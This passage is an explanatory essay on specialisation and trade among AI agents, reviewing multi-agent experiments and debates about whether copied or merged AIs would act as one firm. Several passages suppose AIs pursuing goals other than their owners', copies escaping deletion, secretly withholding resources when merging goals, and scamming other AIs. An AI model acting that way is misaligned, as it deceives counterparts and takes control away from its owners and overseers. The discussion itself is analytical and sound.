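| Two cooks in a video game | None at the start; roles arose in training | Shared |
| Teams of language models | Researchers set the roles | One goal for the whole team |
| A fruit market | Tastes and abilities built in; some agents became merchants | Separate |
| An auction for turns | Roles or tools built in; instructions then evolved | A separate account for each agent |
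| A market for image questions | Different models | One total cost for the whole system |

### When two cooks get in each other's way

Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, propose that equally capable agents should specialise when a bottleneck, such as a single pot or a narrow passage, keeps them from doing the whole job side by side. In an expensive restaurant, one chef makes sauces and another roasts the meat, while in a fast-food kitchen each cook can prepare whole orders.

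Their formula adapts Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a job runs when more processors share it. It gives the speed-up from adding another generalist, meaning an agent that does every step of the job itself:

*S* = 1 / Σ (*f*<sub>*i*</sub> / *s*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the total time that step *i* takes, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is how many times faster that step goes with the extra agent. If up to *B*<sub>*i*</sub> agents can do the step at once, the *N*th agent speeds it up by a factor of

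*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = min(*N*, *B*<sub>*i*</sub>) / min(*N* − 1, *B*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Suppose half the work needs a station that only one agent can use at a time, and the other half needs no special equipment. Adding a second agent doubles the speed of the unrestricted half but doesn't speed up the work at the station, so the whole job goes 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or 1.33, times as fast. With a second station, it would go twice as fast.

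A low figure means generalists would spend a lot of time waiting, so Mieczkowski and colleagues expect specialists to do better. But the formula assumes that the steps never overlap. Suppose a loaf takes an hour of kneading and an hour of minding an oven that holds one loaf. One baker makes four loaves in an eight-hour day, and the formula predicts that two generalists would make about five. If one baker kneads and the other minds the oven, they make seven. Two generalists can also make seven if one starts an hour late, so that they never need the oven at the same time.

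Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out agents who switch roles like this. A bottleneck gives agents a reason to coordinate, which they can do by taking turns or by specialising.

### Soup in 3,200 kitchens

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the formula in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents deliver as many soups as they can. They trained the agents with reinforcement learning, in which agents begin by acting at random and training makes actions more likely if reward follows. Both agents got the same reward for each soup delivered. In the first quarter of training, each also got a shrinking bonus for useful steps, such as putting an onion in the pot.

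The researchers scored specialisation from 0, when both agents divide their actions among the jobs in the same proportions, to 1, when they share no jobs. If one agent only handled ingredients and the other split its actions evenly between ingredients and serving, the score would be about 0.31.

In the first experiment, they trained five pairs of agents in each of 3,200 kitchens with different layouts, equipment and recipes, and analysed the most successful pair from each kitchen. About 75% of these pairs scored at least 0.5, and 49% scored above 0.9, although the agents started with the same abilities. Pairs averaged 0.77 in kitchens with one pot and 0.57 in kitchens with two. Extra bowls or serving stations made no significant difference. The score rose from 0.61 in the kitchens with the fewest spatial bottlenecks to 0.86 in those with the most.

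Agents tended to have lower specialisation scores where the formula predicted a larger speed-up from a second generalist (correlation −0.49). They also specialised more in larger kitchens, which the formula did not predict. The second experiment removed the effect of size by using kitchens of the same size. The average score was then 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two, and the correlation strengthened to −0.67.

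The third experiment increased the size of the kitchen without changing the best strategy. For soup made with three onions, the best strategy was for both agents to cook whole soups. In one version, the area the agents could explore grew with the kitchen, and in the other it stayed the same. These are averages over ten pairs, except that the scores leave out pairs that never learned to do anything useful:

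| Kitchen | Specialisation score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.31 | 13.7 |
| Largest, with more room to explore | 0.75 | 6.7 |
| Largest, with the same room to explore | 0.71 | 6.5 |

In both versions, the agents specialised more and earned less in all six larger kitchen sizes than in the smallest. Some pairs never learned to cook, but this explains only part of the lower reward. In one larger kitchen, all ten pairs learned to cook, yet they averaged a score of 0.89 and a reward of only 8.7. But when the room to explore stayed the same, specialisation did not keep rising as the kitchen grew further.

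Mieczkowski and colleagues think agents specialise because part of a job is easier to learn than the whole. An agent that only fetches onions has fewer routes and stations to learn. The effort of learning also makes Rosen's identical workers specialise, but the two cooking agents would have delivered more soup if both had learned the whole job. A developer might be able to avoid this by training many pairs and copying the best one.

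### One language model or a team

Language models already have many skills before they join a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the simplest kind, the members work separately and a program combines their answers. In the second, a coordinator hands out tasks and checks the results. In the third, the members discuss the task as equals. The fourth combines a coordinator with some discussion.

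Each arrangement had the same tools, task instructions and limit on the total number of steps, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team. The table compares the average success rates of the best and worst kinds of team with that of a single agent. A change of +81% means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
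| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suits a team because its members can search filings and news at the same time, while a single agent works through one source after another and often covers too few. Crafting suits a team less because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one member to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the third job was necessary.

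The results for fixing software and command-line tasks are less certain than the others because each arrangement was tested on only 20 tasks with each model.

A team of agents that all run on the same model gains by working on several things at once, each in a separate context. But the agents have to summarise their findings in messages, and may leave out something another agent needs. A single agent avoids this problem because it has its whole history in one place.

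Coordination also took a lot of resources. Kim and colleagues measure overhead, the extra resources a team uses relative to a single agent. It averaged 58% when members worked separately, 263% when they discussed the task, 285% with a coordinator and 515% with both a coordinator and discussion. The team with a coordinator but no discussion did best at financial analysis, with 1.8 times the single agent's success rate. If its overhead there was close to the average, it used nearly four times the resources, or about twice as much per success. Teams and single agents had the same limit on steps, so single agents presumably often stopped well short of it. Kim and colleagues also cite a report from Anthropic that agents used 15 times as many tokens, but they don't give the baseline.

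*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that build a web application. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew. A smaller team can therefore use fewer tokens overall even if each agent uses more.

A coordinator can save work by catching mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination failures multiplied wasted work by 17.2 when members worked separately and by 4.4 when a coordinator checked the results. The share of tasks that teams failed rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent.

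Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. On office tasks, however, the best kind of team did slightly better than a single agent, which succeeded 62.9% of the time. The overall pattern suggests that teams will help better models less on a given task, although better models may also take on harder tasks where teams help. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases they set aside for testing.

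### Learning to barter

The members of these teams shared a goal and had nothing of their own to exchange. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) put agents with separate rewards in a simulated fruit market. The agents had different tastes in fruit and different abilities to harvest it. Each agent learned by reinforcement to increase its own reward, and started with no concept of trade or even of other agents having goals.

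An economics textbook might begin with Alice, who has corn and wants chickens, and Bob, who has chickens and wants corn. Johanson and colleagues point out that this example assumes Alice knows that chickens would benefit her, that Bob has some, that he wants corn and that the two of them can carry out a swap. It also assumes that Bob knows she knows this.

The agents did not learn to trade when they could only drop fruit on the ground or give it to another agent. An agent that gives away an apple loses it, and gets something back only if the other agent has already learned to return the favour. Training therefore discourages giving before two agents can learn that trading benefits them both. The agents consistently learned to trade once the researchers let them make offers and had the program swap the fruit as soon as two agents agreed. An agent whose offer was not accepted kept its fruit.

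The students in Crockett and colleagues' virtual village had no automatic swap either, but they could discuss an exchange first. People outside the laboratory also have property law and customs to protect them if the other side doesn't pay. Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic swap stands in for these institutions, so their experiment cannot explain how they arise.

Once the agents could trade, their behaviour mostly changed with supply and demand as economists would expect. Fruit was cheaper where it was plentiful, and some agents became merchants, buying it there and carrying it to places where it sold for more. The researchers had built in the differences in taste and ability, but they had not assigned any agent the role of merchant.

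The study is now mostly out of date as a guide to what AI can learn, because its agents began with random behaviour, whereas language models learn from text in which people constantly buy and sell things. But AIs with separate owners would still face the problem of giving something up before getting anything in return, however well they understood trade.

### Bidding for a turn

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, used payments to organise agents that all run on the same language model. The model's weights never change, so the agents differ only in their written instructions and in the roles or tools the researchers give them. Each agent has an account, a fixed bid, and instructions that describe when it should act. At every step, the highest bidder among the agents that offer to act gets the turn and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act collects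 the reward for solving the task.

Suppose a planner, an executor and a checker solve a maths problem worth 10, with bids of 2, 5 and 6:

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Change in account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Executor | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Checker | 6 | 10 | +4 |

If the answer is wrong and earns nothing, the checker loses 6. After several losses, it goes bankrupt and the system removes it. Nobody then pays the executor for its work, so it also loses money unless it improves the result. The payments thus gradually reward or punish agents early in the chain for the final result.

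Agents also pay rent from time to time, so those that rarely do anything useful run out of money. The system replaces bankrupt agents with new ones, whose instructions either vary a rich agent's or correct a failed agent's. Each new agent bids slightly more than its rivals, which guarantees it at least one turn.

In the mathematics experiment, the planner, executor and checker could each write only short passages, so none of them could solve a long problem alone. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, the team's accuracy started at 15.9%. After training, it reached 57.0% in the best run, with a mean of 43.9%. The mean was lower than the 51.9% that one unrestricted agent with the same model scores, according to published figures. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the reported result was 45.1%, less than a percentage point above the single agent's 44.3%.

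The finance results are more favourable. Each agent had only one of four tools, such as web search or a search of company filings. After 30 training questions, accuracy had risen from 45% to 60%, while a single agent with every tool scored 45%. The test had only 20 questions, however, so that is a difference of three answers. Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each one mattered:

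| Version | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without new agents based on successful ones | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without new agents that correct failed ones | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Here the full system's mean score is higher than the single agent's score. Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points on average, less than one question out of 20, while stopping either source of new agents lowered it by about 20 points or more. On this small test, the system seems to have gained more from replacing agents than from making them bid for turns.

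The agents also trade much less than the word "economy" suggests. They don't choose their bids or negotiate. Qi and colleagues tried having the language model set the bids, but fixed bids worked better. After training, the researchers switch off the payments and use the bids only to decide whose turn it is. The accounts are separate, but one company can own the whole system and use prices to find out which instructions are worth keeping. The owner is then using a market to manage, although Coase contrasted markets with managers.

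In *Why Keep Your Doubts to Yourself?*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a system even further from ordinary trade. It passes uncertainty about an image between models from different companies. If model *i* charges *c*<sub>*i*</sub> per unit of uncertainty, the system moves the work to model *j* when

*c*<sub>*j*</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>*j*</sub>) < *c*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *e*<sub>*j*</sub> is the share that model *j* can resolve, provided that model *j* has room for the work. A model that charges 6 and resolves three-quarters therefore takes over from one that charges 2, because the remaining quarter costs only 1.5.

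Accuracy on one test was 79.0% with these transfers and 75.5% without them. The researchers call the transfers trades, but a transfer only has to lower the system's total cost, and neither model has to benefit. The owner of two farms could use the same kind of rule to move grain between them.

### The agent with every tool

Qi and colleagues added a generalist with all four tools to the finance experiment to test whether it would win every turn in the auction and drive out the specialists. Its descendants multiplied briefly after about eleven tasks, but their number soon fell back to one and stayed there. The specialists that searched company filings and those that searched the web each grew to between about five and eight agents.

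Qi and colleagues think the generalist failed because its instructions had to cover too many jobs. A specialist's instructions could explain exactly when to use one tool and what counted as good evidence. *SkillsBench* similarly found that exhaustive instructions help much less than shorter ones. But Qi and colleagues' result comes from one experiment, in which a lone generalist joined a group of specialists and agents could improve only by changing their instructions. A developer who could also train the model's weights might produce a stronger generalist.

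Their experiment on scientific questions had the opposite result. It began with separate agents to recall relevant literature, plan, reason and check the reasoning. Over 40 training questions, the instructions of one family of reasoning agents grew from four general points to eight more specific ones, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the result back into the original equations. Descendants of a single agent were responsible for nine of the eleven successful attempts.

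As the reasoning agents learned to do these checks, they had less need for the checking and literature agents, and the auctions began to select shorter chains of agents. Qi and colleagues traced this change through one training run, so they can't show which instruction caused it. But it is what we would expect if agents specialise less when they can acquire each other's skills. The checks were only a few lines of text, which the reasoning agents could add to their own instructions. In the finance experiment, the researchers restricted each specialist to one tool, so it could not acquire another's.

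## Would AIs that can copy and merge trade with one another or act as one organisation?

Qi and colleagues owned every agent in their experiments and decided which tools each could use. An economy run mostly by AIs would have no such experimenter. Whether its AIs traded would depend on who owned them and what goals they had, as well as on what they could copy.

People who expect AIs to act as one organisation may mean that the AIs will share one set of weights, have one owner or pursue one goal. The debate often treats these as the same, but each can be true without the others. Suppose two companies rent the same AI model, one to sell a warehouse and the other to buy it. The two copies have identical weights, but the seller's copy tries to raise the price while the buyer's tries to lower it.

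| Weights | Owner | Goal | Example | Do the AIs trade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | Different | Two companies' copies of one model negotiate over a warehouse | Yes, for their owners |
| Different | Same | Same | A hospital's scan reader and its staff scheduler | No |
| Same at first | Same | Different | One company's copies come to want different things | Perhaps, if the company can't control them |
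| Different | Different | Same | The AIs of two charities that want only to prevent malaria | No need, since each would give the other what it lacks |

A goal here is whatever the AI is really trying to bring about, which may not be what its owner wants.

It isn't always clear how many AIs there are. One reader of *AGIs as collectives*, an essay about groups of AIs working together, suggested counting two sets of computers as two AIs if both would keep pursuing goals after every cable between them was cut. When asked how many different AIs he expected, Barnett compared the question to counting ants, since a colony can count as many insects or as one unit. For trade, the number of owners and goals matters more than the number of copies.

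### A company of copies

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argued that companies could grow much larger if their workers were all AIs with the same goal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Like Becker and Murphy, Dai thinks coordination costs limit how large a group of workers can usefully grow, and he attributes most of these costs to people wanting different things. If every worker were an AI trying to do what the chief executive wanted, the company would have little need for inspectors or bonuses.

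One advantage of size that Dai mentions comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company makes all the chips and another makes all the robots. Each robot needs one chip, which costs 20 to make, and there are no other costs. At a price of *P*, customers buy 100 − *P* robots. If each company sets its price to maximise its own profit, the results are:

| | Price of a chip | Price of a robot | Robots sold | Total profit |
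|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two monopolies | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
| One merged company | 20 (internal) | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |

The separate companies each add a profit margin, and the two margins together put off half the customers. A merged company moves chips between its divisions at cost, so it earns more while charging less. Human companies can merge too, but a bigger workforce is harder to manage, and the extra management may cost more than the merger gains.

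Copies with the same goal could also ask each other what something is worth to them and believe the answers. In Dai's example, a monopolist can't charge each buyer just under what the product is worth to them, because buyers would understate its worth if asked. The monopolist sets one price instead, and loses some worthwhile sales that individual prices would have kept.

Dai concluded that, if output were all that mattered, it might be best for copies of one AGI to control the whole economy. The argument depends on the copies sharing one goal. Running them from the same weights is just a convenient way to achieve that, provided nobody instructs them to work for different people. Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*. He added that a company of loyal AIs could keep secrets better, because it would have no unhappy employees for rivals to bribe.

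Dwarkesh Patel imagines such a company in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Google's chief executive can't oversee about 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers and check every piece of code. A central AI would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learned. Patel expects the copies to differ in skills, which he thinks take up a lot of a model's capacity, and to share most facts, which take up little. The company's workers would therefore be highly specialised but wouldn't trade with one another, like those in Smith's pin workshop.

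He is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He also thinks the conflict between managers and shareholders would get worse, because the AIs would know everything about the company and the shareholders almost nothing. So even if the AIs all agree with one another, the company may not do what its owners want.

### Would copies keep the same goal?

Copies that learn from different experiences may come to want different things. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes a drastic way to prevent this among emulations, which would be software imitations of particular people's brains, close enough to do those people's work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

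Members would agree to be deleted after a short time, before their values could change, and fresh copies of the same saved version would replace them. The group could also save a worker at its most productive moment, then start a copy from that saved state for each short job. If a translator manages ten pages in her best hour but averages four, this would make her two and a half times as productive. Shulman guessed that the gain might be severalfold.

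Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape deletion. Others might accept it if they thought of a copy made the night before as themselves. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He expected groups willing to be deleted to take over an unregulated market. Owners would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of running them, and even a modest advantage would then let one group outbid the rest for computers.

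The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that constantly replacing copies with one standard version would slow innovation, because copies that had adapted to different jobs might be impossible to merge. The best all-rounder could be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Shulman did allow the group to save a new version after a copy had learned a job, but the group would then have many versions, and their values could diverge.

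Dai thought this trade-off would be milder for AIs. A group of emulations that wanted the best worker for each job would have to copy different people, with different values. A single AI could learn many specialities and probably keep its values. Hanson doubted that values can easily be separated from the rest of a large mind, which would make this harder. An AI model keeps its skills and whatever goals it has in the same weights, so training a copy for a new job could change both. But if copies are only given instructions and their weights never change, a new copy starts with the original's values as well as its skills.

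### When everyone agrees but nobody knows the plan

Even if the copies keep one goal, they may face the bakery owner's problem, that workers who agree may still know different things. Rohin Shah raised this problem when he summarised Dai's post for an AI safety newsletter, though he found the post's argument compelling. When he worked in large companies, his aims didn't conflict with theirs, but the company's plan, as far as it had one, was too big and complicated to understand. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might not be worth the effort.

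How much this matters depends on how coordination costs divide between conflicts of interest and problems of information. In the formula used earlier for Becker and Murphy's argument, net output per worker was 10√*n* − *kn*, and the best team had 25/*k*² members. Let the first term now stand for all the advantages of size. If *k* starts at 0.2, the best size is 625 workers. Removing agency costs would change it as follows:

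| Share of coordination costs due to conflicting aims | *k* without those costs | Best size |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.15 | about 1,100 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 2,500 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 250,000 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why Dai and Shah cared how much of the cost comes from conflicting aims. Companies grow in every row, but they grow enormously only if conflicting aims cause nearly all of the cost.

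Dai replied that a huge company could keep its information costs no higher than those of separate companies by using what Hanson calls the "divisions" model. Each division would run like a separate company, and the chief executive would step in only on the rare occasions when coordinating them was worthwhile. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete, so an inefficient one might survive because the company had no alternative to it. Dai suggested giving each division its own accounts and closing those that lost money, but admitted that it could be hard to tell how much a division helped the others.

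By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai was still unsure, because Hanson had written that agents with identical values can still coordinate poorly, and Dai could not find where Hanson explained the other causes. Neither Shah nor Dai had measurements. The teams of language models that Kim and colleagues tested shared one goal, but most types of team used several times the resources of a single agent. That supports Shah's original worry, at least for the models of 2025.

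### Merging goals

AIs with different starting goals could still agree to be replaced by one agent with a compromise goal, or to act as one. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* describes this as merging their utility functions. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. Averaging two models' weights would not be enough, because the resulting model might not have the compromise goal.

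Suppose two AIs each own 100 units of energy. One wants to build telescopes and the other wants to plant forests. Neither trusts the other, so each spends 20 units guarding its supply and has 80 left for its project. If they merge, they no longer need guards and have 200 units between them. Each AI's utility is the square root of the energy that goes into its project, and the merged agent maximises

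*w*√*t* + (1 − *w*)√*f*

where *t* is the energy for telescopes, *f* is the energy for forests, and *w* is the weight on the first AI's goal. If *w* is 0.5, each project gets 100 units. If *w* is 0.6, telescopes get about 138 and forests 62, so the second AI would do better to stay separate. Both gain only if *w* lies between about 0.45 and 0.55.

That range works like the range of prices for English cloth. Merging goals is itself an exchange. Each AI gives up its independence for a share in the new agent's goals, and afterwards the two have nothing left to bargain over.

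The bargain is easy to cheat on. If the first AI secretly keeps 50 units, a merged agent with equal weights has only 150 and spends 75 on each project. The cheat's project then gets 125 units in total, while the honest AI's project gets 75, less than it would have had without merging. Before agreeing, each side needs proof that the other has handed everything over, that no old version is still running somewhere, and that the new agent really has the agreed goal. Merging frees 40 units of energy in this example, so it isn't worthwhile if the checks use more than that.

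AIs could show each other their weights, which people can't do with their brains, but researchers have no dependable way to read a goal from such a long list of numbers. It might be safer for the two AIs to build the new agent together from a design they both understand.

Shulman described how two states that distrust each other, each run by copies of a different emulation, might each check that the other was keeping a treaty. They would send joint teams of inspectors, with copies from both sides. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, and each could warn the outside world of a violation. Their messages would have to be short and public, to prevent secret codes. The states would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved version, so that they would forget any secrets they had seen.

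Shulman thought that such methods could eventually join many superorganisms into a single power. But the same methods would make ordinary contracts safer, and AIs that can trust each other's promises have less need to merge. One reader of *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* doubted that AIs would easily trust each other, expecting that any imperfectly aligned AI that learned how to scam others would do it, and that fraud would increase as AIs became more capable.

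### Copies with property

Hanson thought that emulations could get most of a superorganism's advantages from property, contracts and trade. Someone could agree before being copied that the copy would start with certain resources and would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. The copy would not need to be devoted to the group. Emulations would need laws against theft by strangers anyway, and *Shulman On Superorgs* argues that applying those laws between copies of the same person would cost little more.

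Hanson expected all the workers in some range of jobs to be copies of one intensely trained person, and to coordinate slightly better because they shared values. He saw no reason for this to spread to the whole economy. In nature and in human history, values are more uniform within a brain or a team than within a species or a nation.

In Hanson's economy of emulated people, copies still specialise and trade. A thousand copies of the best lawyer could sell legal advice to a thousand copies of the best engineer. The engineers would have reason to buy it because software can copy a whole emulated person but can't move the lawyer's knowledge into the engineer. AI developers can already combine the skills of related models with little loss, as Kuaishou did, so Hanson's argument for specialisation is weaker for AIs than for emulations. His argument for property is less affected, because two AIs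 with the same skills can still belong to different owners.

Barnett also expects property to last. He thinks the legal system will be fundamentally reformed to include non-human minds. He counts any exchange of property as trade, whether the property is labour, land or a government benefit.

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* claims that AIs may outgrow prices, contracts and property rights. It says that prices exist because information is hidden and contracts exist because nobody can check promises, and it expects both to become useless once a single intelligence can observe all its parts. Property rights, it says, exist because people can't all use the same thing at once. But AIs can't all use the same electricity either. Although a single intelligence could ration electricity without property, separate owners would still need a rule about who gets it, so the essay's argument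 works only if the AIs have already merged into one.

Company secrecy may also keep AIs separate. One of the essay's readers pointed out that an AI working for a company would read internal documents that other copies of the same model had never seen. Copying those documents would be easy, but the company would forbid it.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose rules for markets in which AIs working for different people and organisations pay one another. In one example, a robot asks one that is closer to a job to do it, and offers to pay for the time and energy. The second robot might first pay a third AI, which has the locations of all the robots, to check whether the offer is fair. In another example, two personal assistants want the same holiday flat for their users. One gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend later on something its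 user cares about more.

The robots trade because of distance, so they could have identical skills. Someone who owned both could just send the nearer one. Tomašev and colleagues consider the case where nobody owns both, and their proposals don't show that AIs will continue to have separate owners. They also warn that such markets could crash too fast for people to intervene, as American share prices did in 2010, and that people with better assistants would get better deals.

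### Can one owner know enough?

Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who can't pass it all on. A haulier knows which lorry is going home half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what each customer likes. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether AI removes this obstacle.

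In their model, the manager of a café chooses how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes. No contract can specify that effort, so she and headquarters bargain over the proceeds afterwards. If she owns the café, she can carry on alone when bargaining fails, so she gets a better deal and has more reason to make the effort. If headquarters owns all the cafés, it can coordinate them, which makes her effort more valuable.

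Let λ be the number of times more her effort is worth with that coordination, and let α be the share of its uncoordinated value that she could get without headquarters. With two cafés, the part of her incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6 if headquarters owns them and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership can sometimes be better even below that level, because it also gives headquarters more reason to make an effort.

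Hayek's argument corresponds to the case where headquarters can't acquire the manager's knowledge. It then gains nothing from owning a café that only she knows how to run, and the model always favours local ownership. AI changes this if it can turn what she knows into data, for example by learning from sales records. Headquarters must also be able to process the data. With *N* cafés, of which it can handle *K*, the condition becomes

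λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to be above 4.8 if headquarters can handle 25 of them, but only above 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in American retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. From 1987, Walmart connected all its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each one would stock. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of these changes happened before today's AI, and computers are unlikely to be the only cause, so they are weak evidence about an economy run by AIs.

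Copying knowledge can also help small businesses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that if the knowledge held at a chain's headquarters becomes easy to transfer, local owners could use it without joining the chain. They still expect businesses to centralise where coordination matters a lot.

The model's argument for local ownership assumes that the manager needs an incentive to make an effort. An AI copy that shared headquarters' goal would study the neighbourhood even if it owned nothing there. Scattered knowledge is therefore a reason to let such copies make decisions on the spot, but not to give them ownership. A robot on Mars will have to decide for itself, because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, but it can still belong to someone on Earth.

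Another argument from the same debate may be harder for a single owner to answer. Ludwig von Mises held that without private ownership there can be no real market prices for things like machines, so a planner can't tell where they are worth most. Copies with one goal could calculate their own prices. But if they all shared a mistaken belief, every price would reflect it, and no rival would profit by spotting it. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel takes a related point from the writer Gwern Branwen, that planning inside a company needs some outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide. He therefore expects much larger companies but doesn't think a single one will inevitably take over the economy. This is a reason to have several owners, though perhaps not very many.

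### Cheaper companies and cheaper markets

AI could also make markets cheaper to use. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents may soon make it very cheap to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep them. Coase used the costs of these tasks to explain why firms exist. An agent could collect quotes from hundreds of suppliers in the time a human buyer takes to phone one. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to change what companies make themselves and what they buy. They also warn of new problems, such as congestion and prices that are harder to compare.

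As with the telephone, the size of a company would depend on whether AI cut the cost of managing tasks more than the cost of buying them. If AI cut both to a tenth, the furniture maker from the earlier example would still organise 12 tasks itself and buy the rest.

Shared goals probably favour larger companies. Trading between companies and coordinating within one both involve searching and explaining, which AI could make easier. But copies that want the same thing also stop shirking and hiding information from each other, while a buyer and a seller with different owners still disagree about the price. Better ways to check promises would reduce the cost of that conflict but not eliminate it.

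Whether AIs trade or act as one organisation may also come to matter less. Before AI, the furniture maker spent 78 hours organising its 12 tasks and would have spent 144 buying them. If both figures fall to a tenth, the gap shrinks from 66 hours to 6.6. The company would then gain less from choosing the more efficient form, and laws or existing ownership could decide which form it takes.

Laws against monopoly already stop some companies from merging, and Shah saw no strong reason to expect that to change. He thought a government was more likely than a company to put an economy under one AI. Dai expected some countries to do this by nationalising their industries and giving control to a single AGI, and thought others would then have to follow or fall behind. Shah questioned whether they would have to follow, since a less efficient country, unlike a bankrupt company, survives unless somebody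 conquers it. Dai answered that it would still lose influence over the future. He recalled that many Western intellectuals once supported central planning because they believed, partly on theoretical grounds, that it would outperform markets, and he acknowledged that this was also a reason to be cautious about predictions like his own.

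## Would such AIs still trade with people?

People can't download what an AI knows, though AIs may be able to copy each other's skills. People and AIs would therefore probably still have different cost ratios, so they could gain from trade as Ricardo's England and Portugal did. Noah Smith (2024) argued in his economics blog essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might for this reason keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at every task.

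In one of his examples, a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but still hires the secretary, because his hours are limited and he earns more by making deals than by typing. AI is similarly limited by computing power, which is finite at any given time and which people don't need in order to work.

Noah Smith supposes that an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by working as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by working as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000. So it should do the engineering and leave the medicine to the human doctor. Smith adds that a society made rich by AI might pay the doctor very well.

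The example treats the value of engineering as fixed. If people kept putting computing into engineering, they would finish the most valuable projects and move on to less valuable ones. Once another hour of engineering was worth only $1,000, it would make sense to use AI for medicine too, and the human doctor would have to compete with it.

### The most a person could earn

Suppose an hour of computing can make 100 units of good A or 10 units of good B, and a person can make one unit of either in an hour. Each unit of B made by computing means ten fewer units of A, while each unit made by a person means only one fewer, so the person should make B.

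She takes an hour to make a unit of B that computing can make in six minutes, so nobody will pay her more than a tenth of the price of a computing hour. If a computing hour costs $2, she can earn at most 20 cents an hour. That is still better than making A for herself, because 20 cents buys ten units of A at the 2 cents each costs to make with computing, and she can make only one in an hour.

| Price of a computing hour | Most she can earn in an hour by making B | Value of an hour spent making A |
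|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | $2 |
| $20 | $2 | 20 cents |
| $2 | 20 cents | 2 cents |
| 20 cents | 2 cents | 0.2 cents |

Her comparative advantage is the same in every row, but she might be able to live on what she gets in the top row and could not in the bottom row. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues more generally that comparative advantage implies some human work stays valuable, but doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

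### Will computing stay expensive?

When readers objected that computing would become very cheap, Noah Smith replied that no amount of it would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer and a richer society finds more uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of using it for minor jobs keeps rising. He is right that comparative advantage would survive, but people's wages depend on the price of computing, which could still fall if supply grew faster than demand.

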